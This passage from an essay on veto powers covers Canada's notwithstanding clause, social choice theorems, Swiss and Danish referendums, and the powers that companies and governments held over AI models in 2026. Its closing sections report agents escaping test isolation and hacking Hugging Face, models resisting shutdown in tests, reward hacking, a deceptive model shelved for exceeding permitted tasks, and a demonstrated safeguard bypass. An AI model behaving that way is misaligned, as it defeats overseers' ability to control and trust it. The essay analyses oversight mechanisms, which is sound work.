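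The judges also considered whether a court can declare that a law protected by section 33 violates rights. Such a declaration would work much as it does in Britain. According to *SCC's Bill 21 ruling offers new tool to challenge notwithstanding clause uses* (Mach, 2026), four of the seven judges said that it can. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis argued that a declaration would help citizens hold their representatives to account, because they would know which rights the legislature had suspended. But only three judges would have issued one against Bill 21, so the court made none.

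Hartery (2026), in *Supreme Confusion, Notwithstanding*, doubts that the court settled even the general question. The judgment's statement of the result lists the three judges who wanted a declaration as partly dissenting. A fourth, Justice Sheilah Martin, said she would have issued one if she had not already found the law invalid for another reason, and she left the court on 30 November. In March 2027 nine judges are due to hear a case about Saskatchewan's law on pupils' pronouns, in which this is the main issue. Three of the nine support declarations, three oppose them, and three have not given a view.

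Joe Ortona, chair of the school board that brought the challenge, told the Associated Press that his side would keep campaigning. ABC News' *Canada’s Supreme Court largely upholds Quebec ban on religious symbols* (2026) quotes him as saying, "This is the end of the legal road."

### A weak veto over an AI

The British and Canadian systems differ most when politicians do nothing. In Britain, a law stays in force after a court declares it incompatible with human rights, until somebody changes it, while in Canada, a law that a court has struck down has no effect unless the legislature votes to revive it. If a mayor objected to an AI's budget under British rules, the AI would spend the money while the objection waited for a council debate. The Canadian rule is safer for an AI because the council would have to take responsibility for going ahead.

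Canada's experience suggests that the council should also have to wait for the mayor's written objection, then vote on a motion that names the harm it is willing to accept. If the council could override the mayor in advance, the company running the AI would soon ask it to attach a standard override to every budget, as Quebec did with its laws in the 1980s. With the wait and the vote, Weiler's argument would apply, since the councillors would have considered the objection and decided to accept the harm of rejecting it.

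When an override under section 33 expires, the protection also returns automatically, and whoever wants to keep breaching the right has to win another vote, whereas a blocked plan can go ahead once a delaying veto expires. A city could apply the section 33 rule to a plan to move a homeless shelter against the wishes of the people living there. The council could allow the move for five years. The shelter would then move back unless the council voted, after an election, to renew the permission.

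An expiry date forces people to decide again, but they may reach the same decision. Quebec softened its sign law in 1993, but it renewed its override for Bill 21 in 2024. Like a delay, an expiry date offers very little protection against a step that nobody can undo, such as demolishing the shelter or launching CEV.

The council should not be able to override every objection. Following the Canadian pattern, it could overrule the mayor's objections about buses or shelters, but not an objection that the AI had failed to count everybody's answers. Residents left out of the count would lose their influence over the next budget as well as this one.

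### A court's reasons and a Last Judge's single bit

Weak-form review depends on judges explaining their decisions. If a British court declared a law incompatible with human rights but gave no reasons, Parliament would not know what to change, and voters could not judge whether the court or the government was right.

When a court explains why it rejects a law, it can suggest a compromise that a bare "no" could not, as happened with Quebec's sign law. In 1988 Canada's Supreme Court ruled that Quebec could not completely ban other languages on signs but could require French to be markedly predominant. Quebec overrode the decision. Five years later, after a United Nations committee had also criticised the ban, the province adopted almost exactly the rule the Court had described.

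Reasons also let other people check the person who gives them. Engineers can test the mayor's claim that the stadium will flood, and residents can see a conflict of interest if the mayor writes that a cousin owns the land next door. A judge who has explained one decision will also find it awkward to decide the next similar case differently.

Written reasons don't always make a decision clear. Mach says the Bill 21 judgment runs to more than 500 pages, and lawyers still disagree about what it decided on declarations. Waldron's complaint about *Roe* also applies, since judges can write a great deal without reaching the question that matters. A duty to give reasons is therefore more useful if it specifies what they must contain. The mayor could be required to name who would be harmed, which part of the plan would harm them, and what change would remove the objection.

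A Last Judge's yes-or-no verdict is at least clear, and its secrecy keeps the programmers from steering the result. An AI that read the mayor's written objections every year could learn to word its proposals to avoid them. Publishing reasons helps honest designers fix faults, but it also shows dishonest ones what to hide.

The case for explaining a veto is stronger for the city budget than for the launch. The mayor vetoes budgets every year, the council may need to answer each veto, and residents have to decide whether to keep the mayor. All of them need the reasons, and the city can accept some risk that the AI will exploit those reasons. Before a launch, there is a greater risk that the AI will use the reasons to steer the decision, and the Judge will not face another election or another case.

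As a middle course, the Judge could write reasons that only a few independent reviewers could read. The reviewers would have no contact with the programmers and would decide only whether the Judge had refused on a permitted ground. The Judge could refuse because everyone is dead, for example, but not out of disgust at the marriage laws. This would partly enforce the limit to broad questions, which cannot be enforced if the Judge returns only a 0.

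It would also bring new dangers. Reviewers who could cancel a veto by ruling its grounds out of order would share the Judge's power, and a company that wanted a launch could try to bribe them instead. A Judge who hated the marriage laws in a prediction might falsely write that it showed everyone dead. To catch the lie, the reviewers would need to see the same prediction, and whatever had misled or manipulated the Judge could then affect them too.

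## Could the whole population share the veto?

A mayor or a Last Judge holds the veto alone. A city could instead share the veto among everyone whose values the AI gathers. It could build vetoes into the rule that combines people's values, so that the AI never picks an option that enough people object to. Or it could let the public vote down the AI's output. Economists have studied the first approach for decades, and Switzerland and Denmark use the second for laws.

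### Vetoes that nobody meant to create

Some rules for combining preferences give one person a veto that nobody planned. This follows from work on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, set out its conditions exactly. A finite group of people rank three or more options, and a rule turns their rankings into a group ranking, such that:

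1. The rule works whatever rankings people submit.
2. If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
3. The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how people rank those two.
4. The group ranking compares every pair and is transitive: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Arrow proved that only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. One person's strict preferences always become the group's.

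The fourth condition looks the easiest to relax, because ties need not be transitive. Suppose two residents, Ann and Bob, must agree before the city prefers one project to another. Ann ranks the pool first, then the clinic, then the stadium. Bob ranks the clinic first, then the stadium, then the pool. Both prefer the clinic to the stadium, so the clinic beats the stadium. They disagree about how the pool compares with each of these, so it ties with both.

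Suppose the group ranking must still compare every pair, and strict preferences must still be transitive, but ties need not be. Gibbard (2014) proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* that every rule that meets the other three conditions is then a "liberum veto oligarchy". Under such a rule, a single group decides any question on which all its members agree, and any question that divides them ends in a tie. The group may be one person, which is Arrow's dictatorship, or the whole population, which gives every resident something like a Polish deputy's veto.

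Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein relaxed the fourth condition further in 1972. They required only that the group's strict preferences never form a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. They kept the other three conditions and added a fifth, called positive responsiveness. It says that if x at least ties with y, and one person then moves in favour of x while nobody else changes, the group must rank x above y. With at least four people and three options, somebody is then a "vetoer", which means that whenever this person prefers x to y, the group cannot rank y above x, according to the summary in *Some new impossibility theorems* (Ferejohn and Grether, 1977).

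Dropping the fifth condition does not remove the problem. In *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that somebody still has a veto over some pairs of options once there are more options than people. In a city of a million people, no council would consider more than a million budgets, but an AI could draft that many.

These results are a poor argument for appointing a Last Judge. The vetoer could be anyone, including the resident with the worst judgment. Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, called the oligarchy "vastly unsatisfactory". The veto is also weaker than a mayor's, because it only forces a tie that something else must break.

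The theorems may not apply to an AI, since they assume that it knows only how people rank the options. If it could also compare how strongly different people feel, as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires, it could add up everyone's welfare and meet the second and third conditions without a dictator. Philosophers and economists have long disputed whether anyone can make such comparisons.

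Holliday and Kelley would relax the third condition instead. Suppose three people rank a, b and c, and two of them prefer a to b. If everyone puts c last, a should clearly beat b. But if the rankings are abc, bca and cab, each option loses to another by two votes to one, and no rule that treats people and options equally can rank a above b without creating a circle. Two of the three people prefer a to b in both cases, so whether a should beat b depends on how people rank c.

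### Votes that go round in circles

Circles are also a practical problem for an assembly that can keep replacing one plan with another. Suppose 100 members, in four groups of 25, are choosing among four budgets and need 67 votes to replace the one in force.

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | D | A | B | C |

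Everyone except group 2 prefers A to B, so A would replace B by 75 votes to 25. In the same way, B would replace C, C would replace D, and D would replace A, so 75 members always prefer some other budget to the one in force.

The Nakamura number, named after the game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura, is the number of options at which this can start to happen. It equals the smallest number of winning groups that can have no member in common. When 67 of 100 votes win, each winning group leaves out at most 33 people. Three winning groups leave out at most 99 people between them, so at least one person belongs to all three. With four groups, everyone can be left out of at least one, so the Nakamura number is 4.

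When q votes out of n are needed, the Nakamura number is n/(n − q), rounded up, as Freixas and Kurz (2017) explain in *Bounds for the Nakamura number*. With 100 voters, it is 3 for a threshold of 51 or 60 votes, 4 for 67 or 75, and 10 for 90. Nakamura proved that some option is safe from replacement, whatever people's preferences, only if the number of options is finite and smaller than the Nakamura number. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) restates this result.

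Now suppose that every change also needs the mayor's consent. The mayor then belongs to every winning group, so any collection of winning groups has at least one member in common, and the Nakamura number is infinite. A circle would require the mayor to prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, which no consistent person does.

This is an advantage when an AI writes the options, because it can write so many. Even a threshold of 99 votes out of 100 allows circles once there are 100 options. An AI that controls the agenda could use a circle to lead an assembly to almost any outcome, as in the earlier example where three districts' money went to the stadium.

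But the advantage is only stability. Under the mayor's veto, the budget settles when the mayor refuses the next change, and the budget that remains may be a bad one. A dictator would end the circling just as well. So would some rules that give nobody special power, such as holding a single vote on one plan. And if members disagree only about how much to spend on buses, and each likes a budget less the further it is from their ideal, no circle can form under any majority threshold.

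### A veto in proportion to numbers

In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule for sharing out the veto, under which a group with a given share of the people can exclude slightly less than that share of the options. If t people out of n agree, and there are m options, they can exclude t × m/n options, rounded up, minus one. In a group of 100 choosing among 11 options, 30 people who agree can exclude the 3 they like least, because 30 × 11/100 is 3.3, which rounds up to 4.

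The 30 can exclude an option only if they all prefer the same eight others to it. The options that no group can exclude make up the proportional veto core, and Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option.

Suppose the 11 options are bus budgets of $20 million, $22 million and so on up to $40 million. Seventy residents want as much as possible for buses, and 30 want as little as possible. Majority rule gives buses $40 million. Under Moulin's rule, the 30 exclude the three largest budgets and the 70 exclude the seven smallest, which leaves $34 million.

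People can find such an option by taking turns striking out the remaining option they like least. With 100 people and 101 options, each person strikes once and one option survives. No group of 30 could have excluded the survivor, because that would require 71 options that all 30 preferred to it. Each of the 30 struck out an option they liked less than the survivor, so none of those 30 options can be among the 71. Counting the survivor, that would make 102 options, but there were only 101.

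Sharing the veto this way also deals with the cruel 1% who could take over Bostrom's imaginary parliament. Suppose 99 people rank 101 possible futures in the same order and one cruel person ranks them in reverse. The 99 strike out the 99 futures they like least, the cruel person strikes out the one they like best, and everyone gets the second best. The cruel person has nothing terrible to threaten the others with, unlike the cruel delegates in that parliament.

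Protection is weaker for people who dislike the same plan but want different alternatives. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) considers letting a group exclude an option whenever each member prefers enough other options to it, even if each prefers different ones. Suppose one resident ranks bus budgets of $20 million, $30 million and $40 million in that order, and another ranks them in reverse. Each could exclude the other's favourite, and together they could exclude $30 million because each prefers another budget, leaving no options.

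### Unlimited statements written by AI

Moulin's rule counts options, which is impossible when an AI can keep writing new ones. Chooi and colleagues replaced the count with a probability. They assume that options come from a fixed source, such as a language model with a particular prompt, and measure the size of a set of options by how often the source produces one of them.

A group T can then block a statement if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to it, and

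share of output in S > 1 − T's share of the population + ε

If the allowance ε is zero, a group with 30% of the population can block a statement when all its members prefer every statement in some set that makes up more than 70% of the source's output. If ε is 0.05, the set has to make up more than 75%. Some allowance is necessary because if, for every statement, there is another that everyone prefers, the whole population can block every statement. With ε above zero, the statements that no group can block always make up at least a share ε of the output.

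To find one, their method has the AI draw a large sample of statements. A randomly chosen person removes the one they think is worst, another randomly chosen person does the same with the rest, and so on until one statement remains. The sample size needed grows roughly with 1/ε² but not with the population, so a country needs no more questions than a town. Chooi and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

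For an ε of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula still calls for about 10,800 statements. Comparing every pair would take about 58 million comparisons. Just 30 statements would be enough to include an acceptable one with 95% probability, so nearly all the work goes into identifying it. A real city would have to accept a weaker guarantee or let a model predict most of the answers.

Chooi and colleagues tested smaller samples on simulated people. For each of six political topics, they had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, play 100 invented characters with different backgrounds. It wrote one statement for each character and ranked all 100 statements as each character would. They then applied several voting rules to only 20 of the characters and 20 of the statements to choose a winner. They scored each winner by the smallest ε at which no group among all 100 characters could block it, so zero is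 ideal.

| How the statement was chosen | Abortion | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gradually vetoes their worst remaining statement | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| Points for each place in a ranking (Borda) | 0.0075 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze, the Habermas Machine's rule | 0.0108 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0063 |
| Most first places (plurality) | 0.0865 | 0.0158 |
| At random | 0.0609 | 0.0082 |

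Counting first places did worse than choosing at random on all six topics, since a statement can be the favourite of a few people and intolerable to many. Among these rules, the shared veto did best on every topic, but the Schulze rule was only about one percentage point behind on abortion and less than half a point behind on the others. The case against the Schulze rule therefore depends more on the results it could produce than on its usual results.

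Chooi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a language model that produces 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority. Voters regard the neutral summaries as interchangeable, and a slight majority prefers the insult to them. The insult wins under the Schulze rule, but any group with more than 1% of the population can block it under the proportional veto, because the group prefers the other 99% of the output.

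They also let a language model write the compromise itself, which worked fairly well for a mixed population and badly for a one-sided one. When all the voters were conservative characters, a model given only the topic scored 0.2775 on abortion, worse than a random choice. Giving it descriptions of 20 of the voters improved the score to 0.1065, compared with 0.0013 for the shared veto.

One model simulated all these voters and also wrote the statements they judged. The experiments are good evidence that the rules can differ widely, but real residents might rank the statements quite differently.

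### Who decides which options exist?

A proportional veto lets each group exclude a share of the options, so whoever supplies the options affects how much power that share gives the group. In the bus example, suppose the AI still offers 11 options, but they are now $20 million and every whole number of millions from $31 million to $40 million. The 30 residents exclude the three largest and the 70 exclude the seven smallest, which leaves $37 million instead of $34 million, although nobody changed their mind or lost a vote.

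The same thing can happen to the minority in the last example. If the model produces the insult 60% of the time, only a group with more than 60% of the population can block it. A company that wanted a stadium could train its AI to include a stadium in 90% of its drafts, and opponents would then need more than 90% of the residents to block it.

Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that the source must be broadly acceptable to voters. They suggest using a model before its developer has trained it to behave in particular ways, or drawing a resident at random and writing a statement from that person's point of view. The second method ties the options to the population, so a stadium that 5% of residents want should appear in about 5% of drafts. But this method still depends on the AI describing each resident fairly.

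Two papers from November 2026 extend Moulin's idea to outputs with several parts. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* applies it to choosing a set of winners. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, by Micha and Kizilkaya, applies it to a complete ranking, such as a list of projects that a city funds from the top until the money runs out. If 30% of residents rank 11 projects identically, they could keep their lowest-ranked project out of the top eight places, their two lowest out of the top five, and their three lowest out of first place.

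A group might keep each project it hates from ranking too high and still find several of them near the top. Micha and Kizilkaya add a stronger condition that limits how many such projects can appear there, and give a fast way to build a ranking that meets it. Checking whether someone else's ranking meets it is much harder, and no known method is fast in every case. But they also define a slightly stricter condition that is quick to check, which would suit a city that wanted outsiders to audit its AI. Neither paper removes the basic difficulty, because somebody still has to draw up the list of projects.

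### Switzerland and Denmark

A referendum held after the AI has finished needs no list of options and no model of anybody's preferences. In Switzerland, the public can challenge most laws passed by the federal parliament before they take effect. Anyone who collects 50,000 signatures within 100 days, a little under 1% of Swiss voters, can force a national vote, and the law fails if most of those voting reject it.

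Since the system began in 1874, challengers have forced a vote on roughly 7% of the laws open to challenge. Voters have rejected about two in five of those, or around 3% of all the laws they could have vetoed. As with presidential vetoes, the small number understates the effect. Catholic conservatives used referendums to block so many laws in the early years that in 1891 the governing Radicals gave them a seat in the cabinet. Drafters still consult widely before a bill reaches parliament, partly to avoid a challenge.

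A rejection can also lead to a better proposal. In March 2021, 64% of Swiss voters rejected a law under which private companies would have issued electronic identity cards. Parliament then wrote a new law that gave the job to the state. Opponents challenged that one too, but just over 50% of voters accepted it in September 2025.

Denmark gives politicians the power to demand a vote. Under the 1953 constitution, a third of the members of parliament, 60 out of 179, can call a referendum within three working days of a bill's passing. The law fails only if a majority of those voting reject it and they make up at least 30% of the electorate. The same constitution abolished the upper house of parliament, and the referendum power was meant to give minorities some protection in its place. Opposition parties have used it once, in 1963, when voters rejected four laws about land.

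Neither country lets voters use this power against the national budget, and Denmark also exempts taxes. A budget is hard to reject piece by piece, and a government cannot easily wait for one. By the same reasoning, a city might let residents challenge the rules its AI follows but not each year's spending.

### How the two approaches compare

Denmark's popular veto is far quicker than Switzerland's. The Danish vote takes place within about a month, because the people who can demand it are already in office and have read the bill. The Swiss wait more than three months for signatures, and often several more for the vote. In an emergency, the Swiss parliament can put a law into force at once, but if a referendum is demanded, the law lapses after a year unless voters approve it. Voters kept the Covid-19 law in force this way in three referendums.

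An AI would overwhelm either system. If it made 500 proposals a day and residents challenged 7% of them, the city would hold 35 referendums a day. The Swiss seldom vote on more than about a dozen national questions in a year. But software can apply a veto inside the aggregation to every proposal, as long as the AI predicts what people would veto instead of asking them.

People can manipulate both signature drives and proportional vetoes. In Switzerland, wealthy groups can pay collectors to gather signatures, and in 2024 it emerged that some collectors were suspected of forging them. Under a proportional veto, people can gain by misreporting what they want, for example by saving their veto when they expect someone else to block an option they oppose. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) shows that a voter who fears the worst possible result can quickly work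 out how to lie.

Invented residents are a more serious danger. Ten people out of 100 can exclude one option out of 11. If a bus company adds 11 invented residents who all agree, it gains the power to exclude an option, and the ten real residents lose theirs because they are now ten out of 111.

In Switzerland, fewer than 1% of voters can force a referendum on a new law, but only a majority can block it. That offers little protection to people the majority does not care about. In 1959, two-thirds of the Swiss men who voted refused to give women the vote in national elections, and women did not get it until 1971. That referendum was compulsory because it concerned a change to the constitution, but a majority can also use an optional referendum to deny people rights. Opponents of same-sex marriage forced one in 2021, but 64% of voters supported same-sex marriage.

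A proportional veto lets a minority exclude an option without persuading anyone else. But its strength depends on the group's size, not on how much its members stand to lose. If 100 people are choosing among 11 options, nine of them cannot exclude even one. If a new road would demolish five people's homes, their objection counts for no more than five people's dislike of a bus timetable. Cederborg's proposed change to CEV would let each person decide whose wishes about them the AI counts. This would protect those five better, but it would require some way to tell which wishes are about whom.

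### Faults that a built-in veto cannot catch

If the population's veto is part of the aggregation, the AI has to predict what people would veto, and whatever misleads it about what they want also misleads it about what they would veto. The contributors' vote in Arbital's procedure has the same weakness.

Suppose a programmer's mistake makes the budget AI read every resident's ranking upside down. It counts 70 residents as wanting as little as possible for buses and 30 as wanting as much as possible. It correctly applies Moulin's rule to these reversed rankings and excludes the three smallest budgets and the seven largest. The result is $26 million instead of $34 million. Every group has had its full share of the veto, and an auditor who checked the calculation would find no error.

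A referendum could catch this mistake because residents would compare the budget with what they want. If buses got $30 million last year, the 70 who want more would vote against a cut to $26 million, even if they knew nothing about the code. But if buses got only $20 million last year, the same 70 would accept $26 million as an improvement, and the mistake would go undetected. Asking a random sample of residents whether the AI had recorded their rankings correctly would be more reliable.

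CEV makes this kind of test much harder, because each veto inside the aggregation would be a prediction of what a person would say after learning and thinking more. An AI that had never learned to value privacy could give eight billion people a share of the veto and still predict that none of them would use it against a future without privacy.

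## Who can stop an advanced AI system today?

No deployed AI governs by aggregated values, so nobody yet holds a veto over one. The closest equivalent is the power companies and governments have over today's most capable models. They used that power several times in 2026, often under rules meant for other purposes.

A developer can halt a model's training, hold back a finished model, withdraw it from customers, or interrupt it during a task. Company policies deal mostly with the first two. Interrupting a running system is harder because it usually operates in several places at once.

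### Stopping a system that is already running

An AI agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, a payment system or a company's files, so that it can act as well as write. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) lists six places where someone could interrupt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips they run on, and the power supply. Different firms usually control these places, and interrupting one may leave the others working.

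Suppose the city's budget AI is an agent that pays contractors. A developer supplies the model, a cloud company's servers run the program that turns its answers into payments, and a bank moves the money. If the developer cuts off the model, the bank may still make the payments it has already received. If the cloud company shuts down the program, somebody can start it again elsewhere. Cutting the power may destroy the records of what the AI did, and it won't recover money the contractors have already received.

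A company that can switch off its AI agents may not know that they are causing harm, as an accident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents, with reduced safeguards. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, but it could defend only its own systems. OpenAI had the power to switch the agents off, but it did not know they were responsible until it traced the intrusion to them four days later.

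### Whose decision is final at Anthropic

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, an 84-page document published on 21 January 2026, is addressed mainly to Claude. Mor, Abend and colleagues report in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its first priority is for Claude to be "broadly safe". "Safe" here means only that Claude should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI. If the people and companies Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. The constitution justifies this by Anthropic's legal responsibility for Claude and does not claim that the company is especially wise.

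Under its constitution, Claude may object to a decision and refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape in order to prevent Anthropic from retraining it or shutting it down. It should defer however certain it is that it is right, whereas a robot with that certainty in the off-switch game had no reason to defer to a human.

Stating in a document that Claude should accept shutdown doesn't guarantee that it will, because training can fail to instil the behaviour. Perez cites controlled tests in which some leading models resisted shutdown. Anthropic also needs a practical way to stop Claude whether or not Claude cooperates.

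Anthropic has stopped its own work before. Perez reports that in February 2026 the company undid part of the training of a model called Mythos Preview after finding "reward hacking", in which a model earns high marks in training without doing what its developers wanted. In April it froze some of the environments it used for training. Outsiders learned of both decisions only in August, when the company disclosed them.

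Anthropic's main written commitment is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) calls a voluntary framework. The current version covers three scenarios for what competitors are doing, and in two of them Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if necessary. Perez points out that the policy has no provision for halting a model that is already running. Competition also limits how far a company will go alone. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share-sale filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

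### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board of directors oversees its managers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five trustees, with arrangements to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. The trust owns a single special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says this share lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors but gives it no vote on other shareholder matters.

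The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have less than a veto over a model. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing explicitly gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and rely on the new directors to stop it. They would also have to hear about the release in time. The company must warn them before the board takes certain major actions, as *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains. These include handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter.

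A single vacancy can weaken this power. In early October 2026 the trust had the right to choose four of the seven directors, but one of its seats had been vacant since May. If its three directors had voted to stop a model and the other three had voted to go ahead, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken the tie, and the trust would have lost a vote it should have won with all four seats filled.

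Anthropic sold shares to the public in November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The plan for the sale gave the seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters that the trust does not decide. This share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, whereas the trust's share never expires (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would run Anthropic only once enough founders had left.

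The trustees' backgrounds matter if they are to judge a dangerous model. In October, four of the five seats were filled by the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks suited to good corporate governance, not AI safety. The trust is known to have used its power only to make appointments, such as that of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of it removing a director or trying to stop a model.

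### OpenAI's safety committee and the model it shelved

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has something much closer to a veto. It is part of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, and it can halt the release of a model even if the model has passed the company's own risk tests. The committee can also demand safety measures as a condition of release, which goes slightly beyond a veto. It kept these powers after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

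Management cannot formally overrule the committee, but the committee is part of the Foundation's board, and most members of that board also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever halted a release. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a committee that has had no need to act from one that has been afraid to, the same problem raised by Hamilton's example of the unused royal veto.

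In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. These tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes this explanation to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

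The decision suggests that the tests can affect a launch, even after a date has been set. But the company chose to stop its own product, so the decision does not show that anyone could have stopped the company against its will. A deceptive model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so the company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to stop it.

An earlier episode shows how much work can continue during a pause. In its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI promises to halt further development of any model that reaches a "Critical" level of risk until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached that level in hacking. It paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, but according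 to Perez, development continued.

### The OpenAI board and Sam Altman

The best-known attempt by a board to use its final authority over an AI company was directed at a chief executive, not a model. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The board legally controlled the company, and investors, including Microsoft, had no vote and could not reverse the decision.

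Microsoft offered Altman a job and said OpenAI's employees could join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Within five days of firing Altman, the company announced that he would return, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

OpenAI's board had absolute power on paper, but the company's employees overrode it without any procedure for doing so. OpenAI would have been worth very little to the board without its staff, so the directors had to give way or govern a nearly empty company. Anthropic's trustees could meet the same resistance if they replaced directors to stop a popular or profitable model.

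The case is weaker evidence about vetoes on dangerous AI, because the law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal and concluded that it had not arisen from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation. A board that pointed to a specific danger might have kept more employees on its side, though nobody has tested this.

### The export order of June 2026

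Governments have leverage that employees cannot remove by resigning. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, under the name Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, filters called classifiers sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

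Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees. It acted under export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive from the United States. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone worldwide, including Americans. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

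The government said someone had demonstrated a way round the model's safeguards. Perez notes that the government disclosed no specific national security finding and never published the order or its exact legal basis. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models could do comparable things, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

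Neither a court nor Congress overturned the order. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated method, the government allowed access to return in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. The order was in effect a suspensive veto that lasted 19 days, though nobody had fixed its length in advance. Because Anthropic had to change its product to end the veto, the power to refuse worked partly as a power to amend, as it did when the mayor repeatedly rejected the city budget.

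An executive order on AI published a week before the directive had set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to new models. It stated that nothing in the section creating the scheme authorised compulsory approval before release. Yet the government also got OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model that month through a request based on voluntary agreements. OpenAI complied under protest, and after what had happened to Anthropic, a company had good reason to treat such a request as compulsory.

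### When the power to stop a model counts as a danger

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier's products out of government work on security grounds.

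Two courts have ruled differently on the label, under different laws. On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, according to the timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

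Military customers understandably worry that a supplier able to change or restrict a model after selling it could interfere with an operation it disapproves of. But the same kind of control allowed Anthropic to obey the June order within hours. A developer that gave up all influence over a model would reassure these customers, but it could no longer stop the model if it proved faulty.

The same conflict could arise in the city. If the developer of the budget AI can shut it down, the residents depend on the developer's goodwill. If the city removes that ability to protect itself from the developer's threats, nobody outside the city can stop the AI when the mayor has been bribed. The city could, for example, let the developer keep the ability but require a court order to use it, so that a court makes the decision and the developer carries it out.

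### What the laws provide

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company frameworks for AI from the United States, Europe, Asia and international bodies. Only seven contained a binding requirement about stopping an AI system: the EU's AI Act, a California law, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. He counted a requirement if it gave an authority power to order a halt, obliged a company to carry one out, or made developers build in the ability to stop the system.

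Legal powers to stop an AI system often cover something narrower than a dangerous system. California's law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else. Chinese regulators can suspend a service, mainly to control illegal content. Only the laws of the EU, Korea and Vietnam provide for halting an AI system in operation.

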